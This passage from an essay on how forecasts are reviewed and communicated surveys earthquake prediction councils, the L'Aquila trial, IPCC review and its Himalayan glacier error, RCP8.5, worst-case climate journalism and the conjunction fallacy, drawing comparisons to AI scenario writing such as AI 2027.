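The publicity did get governments' attention. Sagan testified to Congress, which ordered the Defense Department to study the subject. In 1985, the department accepted that a nuclear winter was possible but concluded that the finding only strengthened existing policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study* reports that Sagan would have graded the study a D, or perhaps a C minus, as a student paper, and that the assistant secretary Richard Perle replied that he hadn't heard "a word of science". President Reagan cited nuclear winter to support his planned missile defence system, which Sagan opposed.

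The Soviet government declared nuclear winter proven and used it to argue for arms control. An American specialist, Leon Goure, told Congress in 1984 that he saw no public sign of any effect on Soviet military doctrine. There is better evidence that Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power later, took the idea seriously. In 1988 he mentioned Sagan to Reagan as an important influence, and the physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had said the idea increased his concern about nuclear war. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that the theory affected the American debate and also resonated in the Soviet Union. But Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that it had a significant effect on either country's arms reductions. Gorbachev had many other reasons to want them, including the cost of the arms race. If the theory helped persuade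 him, it may have done so partly through figures that scientists were already lowering.

Publishing eight weeks early can have added little to this influence. Sagan would have been just as famous on 23 December, and a Parade article that weekend would have reached about as many people. The early release did help draw reporters to the conference. But it also led opponents to complain about procedure for years, and it associated the theory so closely with Sagan that people judged the theory by their opinion of him.

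Waiting for scientists to agree would have been a far worse mistake, since they still had not agreed 42 years later. But someone could have spent an afternoon comparing the Parade article with the paper before the article was printed, and would probably have caught the sentence about longitude and latitude.

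## Earthquake predictions and the councils that judge them

In 1983, the United States had a standing body to judge earthquake predictions but none to judge claims about nuclear winter. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council advises the director of the US Geological Survey (USGS), the government's earth science agency, on whether a prediction has scientific merit. *Proceedings of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (Frizzell, 1993) sets out its rules. The director appoints a chair, a vice-chair and 8 to 12 other members. The chair cannot work for the USGS, and at least half the members must come from outside it. Working groups do most of the detailed study, and council members who join one do not vote on its findings. The council judges other people's predictions rather than making its own, and the director decides what to tell the public.

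Frizzell dates the council to 1979, while USGS's *National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC)* gives 1980. Lynn Sykes, an early member, recalled in an American Institute of Physics oral history, *Lynn Sykes*, that the council began with a single case, the prediction of a giant earthquake off Peru.

### Brady's prediction and the hearing of January 1981

Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, studied rock bursts, in which rock deep in a mine suddenly shatters. He believed small cracks follow a recognisable pattern before a burst, and that the same process on a much larger scale produces earthquakes. In October 1974, an earthquake of magnitude 8.1 near Lima killed 78 people. Its aftershocks died down abruptly that November, which Brady took as a sign that a far larger earthquake was coming. William Spence of the USGS supported him.

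The prediction kept changing. The table draws on Hough (2010), *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction*, and a March 1981 report in The Christian Science Monitor, *An earthquake warning has been discounted*.

| Date of the prediction | What Brady expected |
|---|---|
| August 1977 | Magnitude 8.4 in late 1980 |
| June 1978 | Magnitude about 9.2 in late October or November 1981 |
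| May 1980 | One major earthquake in August 1981 and another in May 1982 |
| By March 1981 | Major earthquakes on 10 August and 15 September 1981 |
| April 1981 | A foreshock of magnitude 8.2–8.4 on 28 June, then one above magnitude 9 |
| By early July 1981 | The first large shock on 10 July |

Peruvians began to hear about the prediction in late 1979. The following February, the president of the Peruvian Red Cross asked the US government for emergency supplies. The list leaked to the press, which seized on its request for 100,000 body bags. USGS experts already found the theory unconvincing, but none had attacked it directly. Rob Wesson, one of these experts, explained why in a letter that April: "Who wants to state that there will be no large earthquake in Peru?"

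The council finally heard Brady in Golden, Colorado, on 26 and 27 January 1981, in front of television crews. He had expected two days to explain himself, but the chair, Clarence Allen, asked him and Spence to finish in five hours. Brady spent part of the first day on new ideas about magnetic forces and on equations he compared with Einstein's. The members had received nothing about these ideas in advance, and Allen stopped him because nobody could follow him. The next morning a Denver newspaper described the panel as unable to understand a scientist's mathematics.

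The members were less polite on the second day. Wesson asked how they could be sure that Brady had not got his prediction from *The Tibetan Book of the Dead*. They kept asking for equations until he produced a simple one, in which the warning pattern lasts longer before a larger earthquake. By Brady's own account, the pattern had lasted about eight years before the 1971 earthquake at Sylmar, California, yet he expected a vastly larger earthquake in Peru after only seven. He replied that other factors, such as temperature, also mattered, but he could not show how.

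The council concluded that nothing in the data or the theory supported the predicted times, places and magnitudes. It added that nobody could rule out a major earthquake on any given day.

Three social scientists who wrote a book about the episode thought the seismologists had reacted with the hostility scientists often show to ideas that threaten their own. Hough, a USGS seismologist who relied partly on the council members' recollections, sides with the council. The hearing was certainly badly prepared. If the council had received Brady's theory in writing weeks earlier, it would not have had to interrupt him on camera. But the contradiction about Sylmar counts against his prediction, however rudely the council treated him.

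The Christian Science Monitor reported in March that the Peruvian government could now relax. But when the USGS official John Filson arrived in Lima on 25 June, at the American embassy's request, he found the streets eerily quiet. Property prices had collapsed, his hotel had about a third of its normal bookings, and many people who could afford to leave had gone for the weekend. The ambassador's wife served tuna sandwiches because the cook had gone home to be with her family.

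The predicted earthquake did not occur on 28 June. Spence had withdrawn his support earlier that month, and Brady retracted the prediction on 20 July. Filson had worried that if Brady could keep moving the date, he would "eventually get a hit" and people would believe the theory.

The council rejected the prediction five months before the first predicted date, but by then it had been circulating in Peru for over a year. Paul Krumpe, an adviser at the US disaster aid office, kept promoting Brady inside the government after the hearing, so Peruvian officials were hearing more than one American opinion. Filson repeated the rejection in person during his visit, and it made the front pages. This probably did more to settle the matter in Lima than the hearing had, although the uneventful Sunday helped.

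### Browning's date and the five-month wait

Iben Browning was a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology who gave popular talks on climate and history. He predicted a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid, Missouri, within two days of 2 or 3 December 1990. The sun and moon would then be pulling unusually hard on the earth's crust, and he thought this could set off a fault that was ready to slip. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993), a USGS report, describes the episode. Its first author is the same William Spence who had supported Brady.

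The place was plausible, because three enormous earthquakes had struck there in the winter of 1811–12. The date had no such support. The pull in December 1990 would be only 0.6% stronger than at a peak in December 1982 and slightly weaker than at one in 1964, and no significant earthquake had followed either. Seismologists in Memphis put the ordinary chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any two days at about 1 in 60,000. Browning was therefore claiming that a minute change in stress would multiply the risk by

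0.5 ÷ (1/60,000) = 30,000.

His reputation rested on earlier successes, which he said included predicting the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989. A recording showed that he had predicted only several earthquakes somewhere in the world, and perhaps a volcano or two, around that date. Such predictions can easily come true by chance. The tidal pull peaks at every new and full moon, about every 15 days, and the world has about 110 earthquakes above magnitude 6 each year. If any of these within a day of a peak counts as a success, he would have about 22 successes a year by chance.

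David Stewart, who had a doctorate in geophysics and directed an earthquake centre at a Missouri university, said he could neither verify nor discredit the prediction but that it deserved serious attention. His support alone let reporters describe a debate between two scientists, although practically every earthquake specialist rejected the prediction. Two newspapers revealed only in October that Stewart had promoted a psychic's earthquake prediction in the 1970s.

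| Date in 1990 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 May | An association of state emergency managers asks the council to evaluate the prediction, and the council declines |
| 21 July | A St. Louis newspaper runs the headline "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously" |
| 20 September | The USGS asks the council for a full evaluation |
| 26 September | An ordinary earthquake of magnitude 4.7 in Missouri alarms the public |
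| 18 October | The council's working group releases its rejection |
| 3 December | No earthquake |

The council had received about 300 predictions since 1977 and fully investigated only those with some scientific merit. That is a sensible way for busy experts to choose their work, but in this case it meant ignoring the prediction that most needed an answer. The working group took less than two weeks once it started, so the council spent almost all of the five-month wait deciding whether to investigate.

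After the rejection, schools announced closures at a faster rate. Many schools in Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana, Missouri and Tennessee closed on Monday 3 December, some of them for three days. In Missouri alone, closures caused up to 40,000 student absences. Some districts had a financial reason to close, because state funding depended on attendance and they expected half-empty classrooms. State emergency agencies spent $200,000 responding to the prediction, and Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million for earthquake insurance. Spence and colleagues put the total economic effect at many tens of millions of dollars, without a breakdown. The insurance was still useful, because the region has a serious long-term earthquake risk. A local official in Missouri argued that Browning was doing "a great service" even if he was wrong, because people were finally listening.

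Many officials used the publicity to hand out advice on preparing for earthquakes without saying whether they believed the prediction, and recipients took the advice as a sign that they did. When seismologists said that nobody can predict earthquakes but that one could always happen, the second half sounded like a concession to Browning. Memphis State University put a rebuttal in the same envelope as its advice, and Spence and colleagues had the impression that people around Memphis stayed calmer. They admit that this is subjective, and one of them ran the earthquake centre that sent out the envelopes.

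They recommended that press officers watch for growing coverage of a prediction and that scientists respond immediately, whatever the prediction's merit. Attention would prompt the review, as it did for titotal's critique of AI 2027, but the review would start while attention was still growing. The council would also have had an easier job than a similar body for AI. Its working group could compare Browning's 50% probability with a long record of earthquakes, but there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a base rate.

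The council later lapsed, and the USGS re-established it in 2006. It can work quickly. In September 2020, when small earthquakes clustered near the southern end of the San Andreas fault in California, the USGS convened it by telephone under an exemption from the usual public notice.

### L'Aquila and the wish to reassure

After the Peruvian episode, the USGS seismologist Barry Raleigh warned that people might sue a scientist for raising a false alarm or for staying silent before a real earthquake (*The perils of predicting earthquakes*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1981). Italian prosecutors later brought a different kind of case, against defendants whose statements, people said, had made them feel safer.

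From January 2009, small earthquakes shook the city of L'Aquila, in central Italy, more often than usual. Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, issued predictions based on measurements of radon gas. Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) report in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* that at least two of these were false alarms, and that they found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake. But his warnings frightened people, and on 31 March the national Civil Protection Department brought its scientific advisers, the Major Risk Commission, to L'Aquila.

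*Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) quotes a wiretap from before the meeting. The department's head, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official that the experts were coming because "we want to reassure the public", and that it was "more of a media operation". He already knew they would say that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence because they released energy and so prevented a damaging earthquake.

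This is a common mistake. The energy of an earthquake grows by a factor of about 32 with each whole step in magnitude, so the earthquake that eventually came, of magnitude 6.3, released about

10^(1.5 × 2.3) ≈ 2,800

times as much as a tremor of magnitude 4. A hundred such tremors would have released less than 4% of its energy. A fact sheet that Memphis State University gave out during the Browning scare had already told people that small earthquakes are no safety valve for a large one.

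Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, nevertheless told reporters before the meeting that, according to scientists, there was "no danger" because the tremors were discharging energy. The commission was more careful, and found no reason to treat a series of small tremors as a sure predictor of a strong one. That was correct, but it left out that the tremors had made a strong one more likely.

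Late on 5 April, a shock of magnitude 3.9 hit the city. Local people often spend the night outdoors after such a shock, and Vincenzo Vittorini discussed doing so with his wife and their nine-year-old daughter. He remembered the official statements and persuaded them to stay in. The main earthquake came at 3:32 in the morning, and their building collapsed, killing his wife and daughter. In all, 309 people died.

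Jordan estimates that the tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake perhaps a hundredfold, but from a very low level. Suppose the chance in an ordinary week is 1 in 50,000. A hundredfold increase makes it 1 in 500, so a mayor who evacuates the city will be wrong 499 times out of 500. At the same odds, a family can reasonably decide to sleep in the car, because doing so is little trouble. If officials had announced the increase and reminded people how to prepare, families could have made that choice themselves. Instead, the officials responded to Giuliani's predictions by addressing whether a large earthquake was coming, and most people understood their answer as no.

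Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter, alleging that they had assessed the risk in a "generic and ineffective" way and given the public incomplete and contradictory information. Scientific societies around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but prosecutors had not accused the defendants of failing to predict one. A court convicted all seven on 22 October 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the scientists, attributing the false reassurance to De Bernardinis's interview, and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

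The appeal ruling fits the order of events, since De Bernardinis spoke before the scientists had met. But the commission's process was still weak, because Bertolaso had called the meeting, chosen its purpose and settled its message in advance, and the scientists did not publicly correct the claim about energy. The American rule that an outsider must chair the council gives some protection against this, though the chair must also be willing to contradict an official in public.

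### The international commission's guidelines

A few weeks after the earthquake, the Italian government appointed ten scientists from Italy and abroad, with Jordan as chair, to recommend something better. They started on 12 May 2009, announced their findings that October and delivered the full report on 30 May 2011, according to the Italian Civil Protection Department's *International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection*.

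Jordan and colleagues distinguish a prediction, which says that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place and period, from a forecast, which gives a probability between zero and one. By this definition, "no danger" was also a prediction, and it had no better basis than Giuliani's. Jordan and colleagues found no reliable method for predicting large earthquakes over days or weeks. They therefore advised governments to publish short-term probabilities from models that experts have reviewed and tested on past earthquakes and on new ones as they occur.

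Governments should publish these figures regularly, even when nothing is happening, so that people know what number is normal before a crisis. Officials should also decide in advance what probability will trigger each level of alert, by weighing the costs of acting against the benefits. Jordan thinks scientists should supply the probabilities and leave evacuation decisions to officials. Regular publication would have made Bertolaso's plan harder to carry out, because it is difficult to present a figure that has just risen a hundredfold as good news.

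The commission found no complete national system in the six countries it examined, which included Japan and the United States. It also conceded that nobody had convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add to long-term measures such as building codes. Jordan, who sat on California's earthquake council, admitted that the council's procedures did not meet the new standards either.

### Two stories about a dated disaster

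Officials sometimes write disaster stories themselves. In 2008, USGS scientists and their partners imagined a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southern San Andreas fault at 10 a.m. on 13 November that year. *The ShakeOut Scenario* (Jones, Bernknopf and colleagues, 2008) describes its effects across the region. In the scenario, movement along the fault cuts roads, railways, pipelines and cables. About 1,600 fires start, and the worst-hit areas may have no tap water for six months. About 1,800 people die, and losses total $213 billion.

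More than 300 people contributed. Four teams modelled the shaking independently, and engineers from the water and electricity companies sat on panels that estimated the damage to their own networks. A special panel of structural engineers considered the most alarming claim, that some steel-framed towers would collapse, and called it "a credible scenario". The team then put five collapsed towers into the story. Two reviewers read the whole report, and specialists checked the parts in their fields. The organisers chose these experts themselves, but matched reviewers to subjects much more closely than the AI 2027 team had.

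Jones and colleagues say they are not predicting this earthquake and do not need to. Earthquakes of this size have struck that fault about every 150 years on average, and part of it had not moved for more than 300 years. The Washington Times (2008) reported the agency's estimate of a 46% chance that California would have an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or larger within 30 years. Readers therefore got a probability for the general danger and a story about one possible earthquake. The report also lists purposes it should not be used for, such as deciding where to live or changing building codes. The Citrini memo could have included a similar warning not to trade on it.

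The team released the report at a congressional hearing on 22 May 2008, according to Insurance Journal (2008), and called it version 1.0 because they expected corrections. ShakeOut's website also offers a 24-page version, subtitled "A Story That Southern Californians Are Writing". In November 2008, emergency services used the scenario for a large exercise, and millions of residents practised taking cover at a set time. The exercise prepared people much as the Missouri official had hoped Browning's prediction would, but nobody had to believe that an earthquake would strike on the chosen date.

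A Japanese comic book had the opposite effect in 2025. Ryo Tatsuki's *The Future I Saw*, based on the artist's dreams, became famous because the cover of the 1999 edition had mentioned a great disaster in March 2011, the month of Japan's earthquake and tsunami. A new edition in 2021 predicted a worse disaster in July 2025, and many readers came to expect it on the 5th. The rumour spread especially widely in Hong Kong, where travellers cancelled trips to Japan and airlines cut flights there.

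In mid-June, after airlines had already changed their schedules, the head of Japan's weather agency, Ryoichi Nomura, called the rumour a hoax. He said that scientists cannot predict the date, place and size of an earthquake, and asked people to prepare anyway because one can strike Japan at any time. The same two statements had confused people in Missouri, but Nomura rejected the rumour much more bluntly than most seismologists had at first rejected Browning's prediction.

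No disaster happened on 5 July. On 30 July, an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 off Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, sent a tsunami towards Japan. Some fans counted this as a correct prediction, although the waves in Japan stayed below a metre and a half and the comic had placed the disaster far to the south.

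## Climate projections and worst-case journalism

The IPCC has to check assessments that run to thousands of pages, whereas an earthquake council can focus on one prediction. At least one climate scientist has suggested review like the IPCC's for AI scenarios. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its assessments come in three volumes, on the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it, and a shorter Synthesis Report combines the three.

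### Two hundred thousand comments

Chapter authors write a first draft, which any expert may comment on. Reviewers declare their own expertise when they register, so the IPCC (2024) warns that having been a reviewer is not in itself a qualification. They also promise not to quote or circulate the draft. The authors then write a second draft, along with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that ministers are most likely to read. Experts and governments comment on both. Governments can comment on the summary in writing once more before they meet to approve it.

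According to the IPCC, each chapter of its latest full assessment, the sixth, had at least two review editors, who checked that the authors took substantive comments seriously. The authors had to answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC published the drafts, comments and answers along with the finished report.

| Part of the assessment | First draft | Second draft | Final government review | Total |
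|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
| Effects and adaptation | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
| Limiting climate change | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |
| Synthesis Report | – | 6,841 | – | 6,841 |
| All | | | | 206,478 |

At the final meeting, governments go through the summary line by line until they agree on it. The IPCC explains that they accept the underlying chapters as a whole, without negotiating the wording. The scientists attend and can reject any change to the summary that the chapters don't support. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, noted in its inquiry *Climate change assessments* (2010) that these meetings commonly end with an all-night session, which favours large delegations and people with stamina. *Politics of approval*, an academic study of the process, reports that governments often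 receive the last draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the meeting opens.

Governments do not always tone the science down. A Dutch government agency found that the 2007 summary on the effects of climate change focused more on harmful effects than the chapters did, and the governments had agreed to that approach.

### A date for the Himalayan glaciers

In the same 2007 volume, the chapter on Asia stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, "perhaps sooner", if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. According to the next sentence, their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by that year, which would leave a fifth of it. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF.

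The Asia chapter received 1,553 comments, but few concerned this passage. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. Experts made 12 comments on the section in the second draft, two of which questioned the claim. David Saltz, an ecologist, pointed out that 100,000 square kilometres of glacier could not remain if the glaciers had disappeared. The authors noted beside his comment that they had "missed to clarify this one" and did not change the text. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim was true of the large glaciers in the western Himalaya, some of which were growing, and named papers to consult. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers and would consider them for the final version.

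The Indian government called the conclusion "very drastic" in its comments on the draft summary and asked the authors to support it with a reference or delete it. The authors cut the passage while shortening the summary, but it stayed in the chapter and in a longer technical summary.

The reviewers had therefore given the authors enough to find the mistake, but the authors did not follow up on the comments, and the review editors did not require them to. More reviewers would probably not have helped, because someone still had to act on their comments.

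More than two years passed before the error became widely known. RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), a post on a climate scientists' blog, credits John Nielsen-Gammon with explaining the problem on his own blog in December 2009. *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim* (Vaughan, 2010) reported that New Scientist had then traced the date to a 1999 interview with one scientist. On 20 January 2010, the leaders of the IPCC (2010) admitted that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and that the authors had not properly applied the IPCC's standards of evidence. They stood by the broader conclusion that glaciers would lose ice faster during this century.

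That March, the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to investigate. Its committee of 12 could work out what had gone wrong because the IPCC had kept every comment and answer. Sagan would not release the transcript of his closed meeting in 1983, so nobody could investigate it in the same way.

The IPCC already had a rule that might have prevented the error. Authors who used a source that had not been peer-reviewed had to assess its quality themselves and label it in the reference list. The committee found few such labels in the 2007 report. It asked for clearer guidance on which sources are unacceptable, and for review editors to use the authority they already had. It did not recommend banning sources without peer review, because on some subjects there is little else. In the 2001 assessment, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references on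 physical science, but only 59% of those on the effects of climate change and 36% of those on limiting it.

The committee also wanted review editors to pick out the most serious objections, so that authors could answer these in detail and skip comments about wording. The IPCC has not gone that far, and still promises a written answer to each comment on the two drafts. This is fair to reviewers, but an author with thousands of comments can easily answer a serious objection as briefly as a spelling correction. The IPCC did adopt a protocol for handling possible errors in published reports.

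The committee thought the review would not be truly independent even if all its recommendations were adopted, because the scientists in charge of each volume also choose its review editors. At a journal, the editor who oversees the review has not helped to produce the manuscript. The committee suggested that a separate group could oversee the review, but was unsure which scientific body had the standing and staff for such a large task.

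### "The Uninhabitable Earth"

On 9 July 2017, New York Magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", an article by the journalist David Wallace-Wells about what climate change could do if people failed to cut emissions. It covered lethal heat, famine, unbreathable air, endless war and economic collapse. Within five days it was the most-read article in the magazine's history.

Wallace-Wells told readers that the article resulted from dozens of interviews and exchanges with researchers. One of them, the climate scientist Michael Mann, criticised it the next day, and Common Dreams' *Fear Won't Save Us* (2017) carried his response. Experts can help a journalist learn the subject in interviews without seeing what the journalist will write. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, objected that the mention of interviews implied that scientists agreed with the article. Sagan had given Parade's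 readers a similar impression when he wrote that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised his results.

By 13 July, sixteen scientists had reviewed the article on Climate Feedback, a website where researchers annotate popular climate stories. Climate Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* (2017) reports that they rated the article's overall scientific credibility as low and that a majority labelled it alarmist, imprecise and misleading.

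One claim they disputed was that new satellite measurements showed the world had warmed "more than twice as fast" since 1998 as researchers had believed. Mann called this untrue because a correction had only brought one dataset, which used to show less warming than the others, into line with them. Carl Mears, who works for the company that produces the dataset, said the claim was true of his company's data but misleading without context. The corrected warming trend was about 2.6 times the old one when measured from January 1998, which was unusually hot, but only 1.6 times when measured from a year later.

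The article also warned that frozen ground in the Arctic could release its carbon partly as methane, "a gas that multiplies its warming power 86 times over". Charles Koven, who studies the carbon cycle, explained that this figure compares equal weights of methane and carbon dioxide. A carbon atom ends up in one molecule or the other, and the molecule of carbon dioxide is 44/16 times as heavy. For each atom of carbon, the multiplier is therefore

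86 ÷ (44/16) = 86 ÷ 2.75 ≈ 31.

Koven added that most of the old carbon would probably be released as carbon dioxide. David Archer of the University of Chicago pointed out in the article's defence that it had not said otherwise, but he too thought the figure of 86 was misleading, because methane stays in the air for a much shorter time than carbon dioxide.

Wallace-Wells wrote that predictions were "basically unanimous" about unprecedented droughts nearly everywhere people now grow food. David Battisti, whose research the article cited, replied that models agree on drying in only a few regions, such as southern Europe and parts of Africa. Wallace-Wells also used an estimate that grain yields fall 10% for each degree of warming to conclude that five degrees might halve the harvest. That estimate came from field trials in which only the temperature changed. Berg knew of no study that predicted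 global yields would fall by half.

Several reviewers were kinder about the article as a whole. Archer did not think its general thrust was wrong, and Benjamin Horton, who studies sea level, found that most of its statements came from peer-reviewed research. Victor Venema, a climate scientist in Bonn, found many inaccuracies but approved of writing about unlikely scenarios because they make up a large part of the total risk. For example, if an outcome with a 5% chance would do 30 times as much damage as the likely outcome, it contributes 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 to the expected damage, while the likely outcome contributes 0.95. Ignoring the unlikely outcome would leave out more than half of the total.

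This argument depends on the 5% figure, but "The Uninhabitable Earth" gave readers no such figure. Berg sympathised with the attempt to publicise extreme outcomes and agreed that scientists talk too much about the middle of the range. But he wanted the article to state that it was deliberately describing the high end, and to discuss how likely those outcomes were, at least in words.

On 14 July, the magazine published an annotated edition with sources and quotations from the interviews. Wallace-Wells (2017) wrote in his introduction that the four corrections and adjustments so far were minor. He argued that the public underestimated the danger, partly because people had spent too little time on "the scarier half" of the possibilities. He thought far more people were too complacent than too frightened. Mann thought that exaggeration contributed to a paralysing sense of hopelessness, and that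 the established evidence was alarming enough.

Worst cases had received too little attention, which is a good reason to write about them but does not excuse errors about satellites. Correcting the errors also did the article little harm. According to Science Feedback, the organisation behind the review website, the corrected sentence about satellites described the real story as "considerably less alarming than the headlines", and a claim that temperatures had once shifted by ten degrees or more in a decade became five degrees in thirteen years. The rest of the article was as frightening as before, and Science Feedback's list of changes did not include the claims about drought and harvests.

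The exchange took five days, compared with more than two years for the glaciers, but by then the original version had already broken the magazine's record. People who read it on the first day had little reason to come back for the annotations.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Wallace-Wells wrote that he set out to apply the best science to the IPCC's "median and high-end 'business-as-usual' warming projections". The high-end projections at the time came from an emissions pathway called RCP8.5, which assumed a more extreme future than the phrase "business as usual" suggests.

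RCP8.5 is a Representative Concentration Pathway in which greenhouse gases and other human influences would add 8.5 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. Researchers developed it and three lower pathways in 2011 so that teams running different climate models would start from the same assumptions. Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* quotes the original purpose of RCP8.5, which was to represent a "very high baseline emission scenario". In that scenario, governments have no climate policy and people burn enormous amounts of coal.

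Modellers use a baseline to measure what a policy would achieve. If warming reaches 4.9°C without a policy and 2.9°C with it, the policy prevents two degrees. But outside such comparisons, "baseline" and "business as usual" sound like the default future, and the pathways came without probabilities that could have corrected that impression. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, writes that the highest scenarios had always been estimates of worst-case rather than likely outcomes.

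Researchers have dropped SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, from their main set of scenarios. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues introduced seven replacements in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged the high emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

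| Scenario | What it assumes | Warming by 2100, with 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 (2011) | No climate policy, very heavy use of coal | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 (2017) | No climate policy, growth powered by fossil fuels | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| High (2026) | Governments roll back their current policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium (2026) | The policies of 2025 stay in place | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |

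Projected warming is about 1.7°C higher under SSP5-8.5 than under Medium. Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7°C of this gap to progress in reducing emissions, and the remaining degree to the old baseline never having been very likely. By that estimate, someone who treated the highest pathway as the expected one was overestimating warming by about a degree even before solar panels and batteries became so cheap.

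In May 2026, President Trump posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" (quoted in Hausfather, Peters and Forster, *On the death of RCP8.5*). But the scenarios come from researchers who coordinate climate modelling, and the committee, the IPCC, then assesses the results. RealClimate (2026) replied that scientists had planned for years to replace the scenarios, as they do for each round of modelling. Work on the new set began in June 2023 with a workshop of about 40 scientists (Utrecht University, *New global emission scenarios*). RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, was not a forecast, so lower emissions do not prove it wrong, though they do count against the people who presented it as business as usual.

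Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of how researchers used RCP8.5, notes that its replacement, High, is meant for exploring what might happen if emissions rise, not as a reference for comparing other scenarios. The new set has no baselines without climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues also warn readers not to treat Medium as the most likely scenario, but they still give no probabilities. People who need a single expected future will probably choose Medium anyway, as others once chose RCP8.5, although with less risk of a large error.

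The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* states that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the High scenario, because the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than the central estimates suggest. Under the Medium scenario, Hausfather calculates a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. A journalist could still write a terrifying article from the new scenarios, and could now give a probability for part of it.

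### An executive order against unlikely scenarios

A year earlier, on 23 May 2025, Trump had signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that criticised federal agencies for using the RCP8.5 pathway to estimate the effects of climate change. The order calls the pathway's assumptions highly unlikely, including its assumption that coal use at the end of the century will exceed estimates of recoverable reserves. It also cites a fisheries agency that adopted a worst-case projection for a whale population while believing it "very likely" wrong. A federal appeals court had overturned the agency's opinion.

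Under the order, federal employees must be open about how likely their scenarios are. They may rely on highly unlikely ones in decisions only where the law requires it or where the scenarios are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". Berg had asked Wallace-Wells for much the same openness, and much of the order's criticism of RCP8.5 matches what climate scientists have said. The limit on using unlikely scenarios is harder to apply. An agency that plans sea walls or emergency hospitals has good reason to study a disaster it doesn't expect, so the limit's effect depends largely on who decides what is pertinent.

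The order gives that job to a senior political appointee in each agency, who runs the process for judging violations. This process can lead to corrections of scientific information, and the appointee can refer employees for discipline if they have also broken agency policy. The appointee may consult scientists but does not have to. Unless another law provides one, employees and critics have no other procedure for settling such disputes.

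Scientists objected mainly to this arrangement. *Trump's call for 'gold standard science' prompts outcry* (Tollefson and Garisto, 2025) reported that many researchers feared it would put American science under the control of political appointees. More than 6,000 people signed an open letter against the order, according to SEJ's *The White House Gutted Science Funding. Now It Wants to ‘Correct’ Research*. AIP reported that professors David Michaels and Wendy Wagner had made a similar objection in the journal Science.

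Delawalla, Ambros, Bergstrom and other scientists went further in *Trump's new gold standard rule will destroy American science*, an article on ZNetwork. They welcomed more openness in research, but wrote that appointees could now label any research as misconduct on their own judgement. That overstates what the order allows, because it limits misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. But an appointee can intervene without finding misconduct. If a government scientist uses a high-emissions scenario, the appointee can have the work corrected after deciding that the scenario was too unlikely to be relevant.

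## How stories change readers' estimates of likelihood

People who object to unlikely scenarios often fear that readers will come to think the scenarios are likely. Psychologists have studied this possibility since the 1970s. Their results are also relevant to whether a forecast needs more checking when its authors write it as a story.

### A cause that made the outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that a Russian invasion of Poland and this suspension would both happen in 1983. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension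 alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

These figures cannot both be right. A suspension can happen with an invasion or without one, so

P(suspension) = P(invasion and suspension) + P(suspension without invasion).

The suspension must be at least as likely as the invasion and suspension together, because the suspension happens in every case where both happen. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the combination more likely the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman also found it with other predictions for 1983, including one about floods, which they gave to 245 students instead of the forecasters.

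| Outcome | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet suspension of relations | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
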